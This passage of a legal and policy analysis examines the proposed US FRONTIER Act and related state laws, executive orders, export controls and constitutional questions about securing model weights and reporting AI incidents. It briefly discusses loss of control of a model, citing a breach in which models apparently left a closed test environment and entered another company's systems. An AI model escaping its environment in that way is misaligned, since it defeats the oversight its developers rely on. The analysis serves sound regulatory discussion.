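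State legislators also face pressure from the federal government. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. Keith reports that even Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Those risks could include model theft, since a stolen model can be sent to another state in seconds.

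It would probably be best for the federal government to set a minimum standard for weight security, informed by classified intelligence, and for states to be free to enforce it and set stricter requirements.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies that train models above 10²⁶ operations into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

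| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Write and follow a framework; hire an auditor each year to check compliance with it; report on internal use; register |
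| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its protections are adequate |

The spending test covers some companies that the state laws miss, such as a start-up that earns $400 million over three years and spends $2 billion. But a company has to meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only for its own research would not need a framework, however dangerous its models became. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training becomes cheaper, some dangerous models may fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could bring them back in.

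Like California's SB 53, the bill would require a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and would give it a year from enactment to do so. The framework would have to explain how the company secures "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" is clearer than the state laws' "unreleased" because it plainly includes the secret weights of a model that customers use online. The clause does not mention insiders, although its general wording should cover them. The framework would also have to explain how the company uses test results to decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not limit the internal-use requirement to "extensive" use.

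The bill's main difference from the state publish-and-follow laws is that the Under Secretary must set "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days and review them every year. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that frameworks would have to conform to these minimums. The bill would create a written-procedure duty with an adequacy standard if the Under Secretary used this power to set minimum controls on weights, but not if the regulations only listed the headings a framework must contain. The bill's framework section does not expressly require developers to meet the minimums, so Congress should add that requirement and state that the minimums can cover how strong the controls must be.

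The bill's second adequacy test applies only to very large developers. An independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, would assess whether a developer's protections are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weak test for security. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, for an expected loss of $1 billion. A $5 million control on its weights would halve that loss, but the model passes without the control because its benefits already outweigh the risk. A better test would be whether a further precaution is worth its cost.

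A developer that fails has to describe the corrective action it has taken or "intends to take", and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill penalises a developer that does not respond, but has no equally clear penalty for one that responds with an inadequate plan, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Licensed verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, so keeping them careful would depend on the threat of losing their licence.

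For capability findings, the bill requires large developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. This seems to require a new assessment for each summary, whereas the state laws require developers to summarise only the assessments they have made. The bill does not specify who within a company must be told about a dangerous result, and it does not give employees a way to report violations. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the lack of a way for employees to report violations. The Under Secretary could include an internal reporting rule in the minimum requirements, but protection against retaliation would need a statute.

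The bill would also require a developer that redacts its published framework to send the Under Secretary the full version, which would gather sensitive details in one office. Inspectors could instead read the full version at the company.

### Reports and penalties without an injury

The bill changes incident reporting more than anything else. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, their modification or their removal would be a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, as would loss of control of a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four triggers require no harm and that the reporting deadline is now 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft.

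Under this definition, the government would learn of a stolen model before anyone used it. The Hugging Face breach would probably count too, since it is hard to describe models as under control when they have left a closed test environment and entered another company's systems. But the bill does not define the phrase, and a developer might argue that it quickly regained control.

The weights trigger makes careful companies look less safe, because they must report more small lapses. Suppose an engineer copies a checkpoint to an unapproved server. If her company requires approval for every copy, her access was arguably unauthorised, and the company must report it to the federal government within 72 hours. If the company lets every researcher copy weights freely, it has nothing to report. Congress could avoid this disparity by defining authorised access in the statute and reserving the 72-hour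 report for weights that may have left the developer's control.

Dangerous test results would still not count as incidents. They would reach the government in the quarterly summary or in a report published when the company deployed the model. A verifier would also have seven days to report that a new ability had invalidated its earlier conclusions, but the seven days would start only when the verifier learned of the ability, and it might have to rely on the developer to tell it.

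The bill would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the framework and reporting rules, counting each day of a continuing violation separately. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a fine had to exceed $80 million to deter a company from delaying its controls. The maximum penalty under this bill would pass that amount on the 81st day of a continuing violation. The US Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, a remedy the state acts do not expressly provide. The penalties would apply to frontier developers of every size, so a small company that hid a theft would not escape them, as it might under state law.

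Under the June draft, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and bring cases themselves. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended this arrangement as a way to ensure that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". However, it also adds a security risk, because states that opt in appear to be entitled to the verifiers' reports, so more offices would hold them.

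### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has three steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the order can come first. It lasts up to 45 days.
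2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal needs new findings.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Secretary could use an order to improve security, for example by barring staff from using a model until its weights had specified protections.

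The emergency power is better suited to stopping the use of a dangerous model than to securing its weights. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "storage", but the power covers only development, deployment and internal use. If a company had stopped using a dangerous model but left its weights on an insecure server, the Secretary might have nothing to suspend. An injunction requiring the company to follow its framework would be more useful, provided the framework covered old checkpoints.

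### Preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

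A duty to guard weights may fall outside all three areas. The clause would not obviously apply to a state law that required developers to maintain adequate internal procedures for access to weights, used the state's own inspectors to enforce the rule, and did not make companies publish or report anything. It also would not obviously apply to protections for employees who report dangers, because it covers reports by a developer, not by its staff. A company could still argue that such a law interfered with the federal scheme, and a court might agree. Congress should say directly whether states may set security standards for weights.

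Timing is a more serious defect, because the preemption clause has no starting date. Suppose the bill had become law on 1 March 2027. States would have lost their power to enforce at once, but:

- the federal system for reporting incidents would not have had to open until 28 August 2027;
- large developers would not have needed a federal framework until 1 March 2028;
- very large developers would not have needed a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one with room for clients.

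In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready. This change would be easy to make, and without it the country would have weaker rules for a year than it had before.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft included a clause to override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Saxena, that clause would have covered what a developer does before deployment, so it would have been more likely than the July bill to block a state duty on weights. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed it.

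### The November rewrite

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the broad override with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

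Trahan had not released the full text of the revision by 29 November. The July bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine his AI bills for a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which helps Trahan's version, but the president can veto it. Until Congress passes a bill, companies should prepare for the state laws.

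A federal floor is simple to apply only when the state and federal laws differ in one respect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose a state required two approvals for every copy of the weights but gave companies 15 days to report a theft, while federal law required one approval and a report within 72 hours. Neither law is stricter overall. Congress could settle this by applying the stricter version of each duty, so a company would need two approvals and have 72 hours to report.

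### Duties on companies and powers for officials

A bill's wording is a quick guide to whether it imposes a duty or grants a power. "A developer shall establish procedures" creates a duty that applies every day, while "the Secretary may suspend" creates a power that matters only when an official uses it. The FRONTIER Act contains both, and regulation could turn its framework clause into a true written-procedure duty. Utah's HB 286 was a publish-and-follow bill. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal relies more on government review and includes a power to demand a model's weights.

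The title of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act suggests a power to order shutdowns. Such a power is a poor substitute for rules about access, because an order can make a company switch off its own copy of a model but can't stop a thief from running a stolen one. Shutdown orders are more useful for capability findings, because a test may reveal a danger while the developer still has the only copy. But officials can't act on a result they haven't been told about, so the power depends on a duty to report.

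Companies have also written proposals, including a draft bill from Anthropic and a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026. These proposals are not binding unless a legislature adopts them.

### Export controls and sudden orders

Export controls already let the federal government restrict some transfers of technology by requiring companies to get a licence before sending listed items abroad. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published a rule that added certain model weights to the list. It covered weights from models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted any that the developer had published. Most companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

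The rule would have controlled where weights could go but had little effect on who could access them inside an American company. Copying a checkpoint from one server in California to another is not an export. However, export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. A June 2026 federal directive to Anthropic dealt with foreign nationals' access, and the government later lifted it.

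An order based on nationality can be a quick response to a specific espionage threat, but it is a crude security rule. It may exclude the engineer who repairs the storage system while leaving access to a citizen who has taken a bribe. A procedure that limits each person's access to a specific task addresses both cases, and it can still require extra vetting for particular people.

A sudden order can also disrupt a company's work more than a standing written procedure would. Suppose 10 of the 25 people allowed to request access to weights are foreign nationals, and an order revokes their permission overnight. If they include most of the approvers, urgent repairs may stop, and managers will be tempted to give unvetted people emergency access. A written procedure gives the company time to train deputies and test its controls. It also makes a sudden order easier to obey, because the company already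 knows who has access and how to remove it.

Orders have legal weaknesses too. In a commentary on the June draft, the research organisation LawAI objected to using legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. It wanted Congress to fix this with legislation. The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government might avoid that limit by giving a different reason, such as espionage. Congress would have to close that gap to apply the same safeguards to every sudden restriction.

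### Executive orders and voluntary review

Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government review of models and sets rules for handling the models the government receives. A review can give a developer access to federal expertise before a release, but it can't reveal weaknesses at a company that declines to take part. A later president can also revoke the order.

A model sent for review may become another copy that someone could steal. The agency should therefore treat weights and test results at least as carefully as the developer does, and work through an interface when it doesn't need a copy. A statute that made review compulsory should impose these handling rules on the government, because the developer could no longer protect itself by refusing.

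Another order, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It did not repeal any of those laws, which a president has no power to do. Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's attempts to override state law. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override some state AI laws, but a policy statement does not have the force of a statute. A developer that ignored SB 53 because of either document would be taking a serious legal risk.

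Even when Congress has not acted, the Supreme Court reads the Constitution to restrict state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California rule that governed how farmers in other states kept pigs if the pork was sold in California. An unreleased model, by contrast, is not on sale anywhere. A state would have a strong case for regulating weights that a company stores or works on within its borders, and a weaker one if its only connection to the weights is that its residents buy the company's other models. A federal law would avoid this difficulty.

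### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this protection covers source code, the human-readable text of a program, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case concerned export controls on encryption software that a law professor wanted to post online.

Model weights are harder to classify as protected speech than source code is. People can read source code to learn how a program works, but almost nobody learns anything by reading billions of weights, and no person chose each one. But researchers publish and study weights, and a developer might argue that it expresses its views through how it trains a model. No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are protected speech.

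Security rules may be lawful even if model weights count as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. Courts allow such rules if they serve an important public interest and do not restrict much more speech than necessary. A duty to log access to weights and prevent theft would probably meet that test, because it applies whatever the model outputs and leaves the company free to express any opinion.

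A rule about findings needs more care, because findings are plainly information that people communicate. A private company can usually require its staff to keep secrets without raising a First Amendment question, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. But if a statute orders the company to silence its staff, the government is responsible for the restriction. The law should therefore require secrecy only for narrow categories, such as methods for causing serious harm, and should protect reports to the authorities.

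### Compelled reports

The First Amendment can also protect people from having to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising.

Two decisions from 2024 show legal risks for anyone drafting a California rule. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports required companies to give opinions on contested subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court objected to a requirement that online services assess how their products might expose children to harmful content, even though the assessments would go to the government and not be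 published.

A report on model weights is easier to defend. The number of people with access and the date of a theft are facts that involve no political opinion. A test score is also a fact, but "this model poses an unacceptable catastrophic risk" is a judgement, and a developer might argue that the state was forcing it to condemn its own product. The government would reply that the danger is physical and does not come from people reading offensive opinions. That is a good argument, but some courts might not accept it.

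A drafter can reduce this risk by first asking for facts, such as the test, the score, the model version and what the company did next. If the law also requires a risk assessment, it should let the company use its own words and explain any disagreement with the regulator.

Inspections raise a separate issue under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished hotels for refusing to show the police their guest registers on demand. Outside a few closely regulated industries, a business must have a chance to challenge such a demand before a neutral decision-maker. An AI law can give companies that chance and still require them to preserve their access logs while a challenge is pending.

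### Securing weights and licensing publication

Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are laws or orders that block speech before publication. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

An internal security duty controls who may take weights that the company has decided to keep secret, and it ends if the company decides to release them. A requirement to get a licence before publishing would let an official overrule that decision. If weights count as speech, a general licensing requirement for publishing them would face a much harder constitutional test than a rule requiring two approvals to copy them. A statute can make this distinction explicit by stating that nothing in the security duty prevents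 a developer from lawfully publishing its own weights.

The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this distinction. Its framework clause covers nonpublic weights, and a developer registers by filing information and paying a fee, without needing an official to approve its model. The emergency power is more vulnerable to legal challenge because it lets the Secretary restrict deployment, which the bill appears to define as including the release of weights for others to copy. A developer ordered not to publish its weights could argue that the order is a prior restraint.

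The limits on court review would strengthen that developer's case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a system of prior approval must provide prompt court review. Under the bill, a court could not normally review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, which might take 45 days. The bill lets courts hear claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but not claims that the Secretary has misjudged a particular model. Congress could let a judge review within days any order that prevents publication, and keep the slower process for orders that restrict only a company's internal use.
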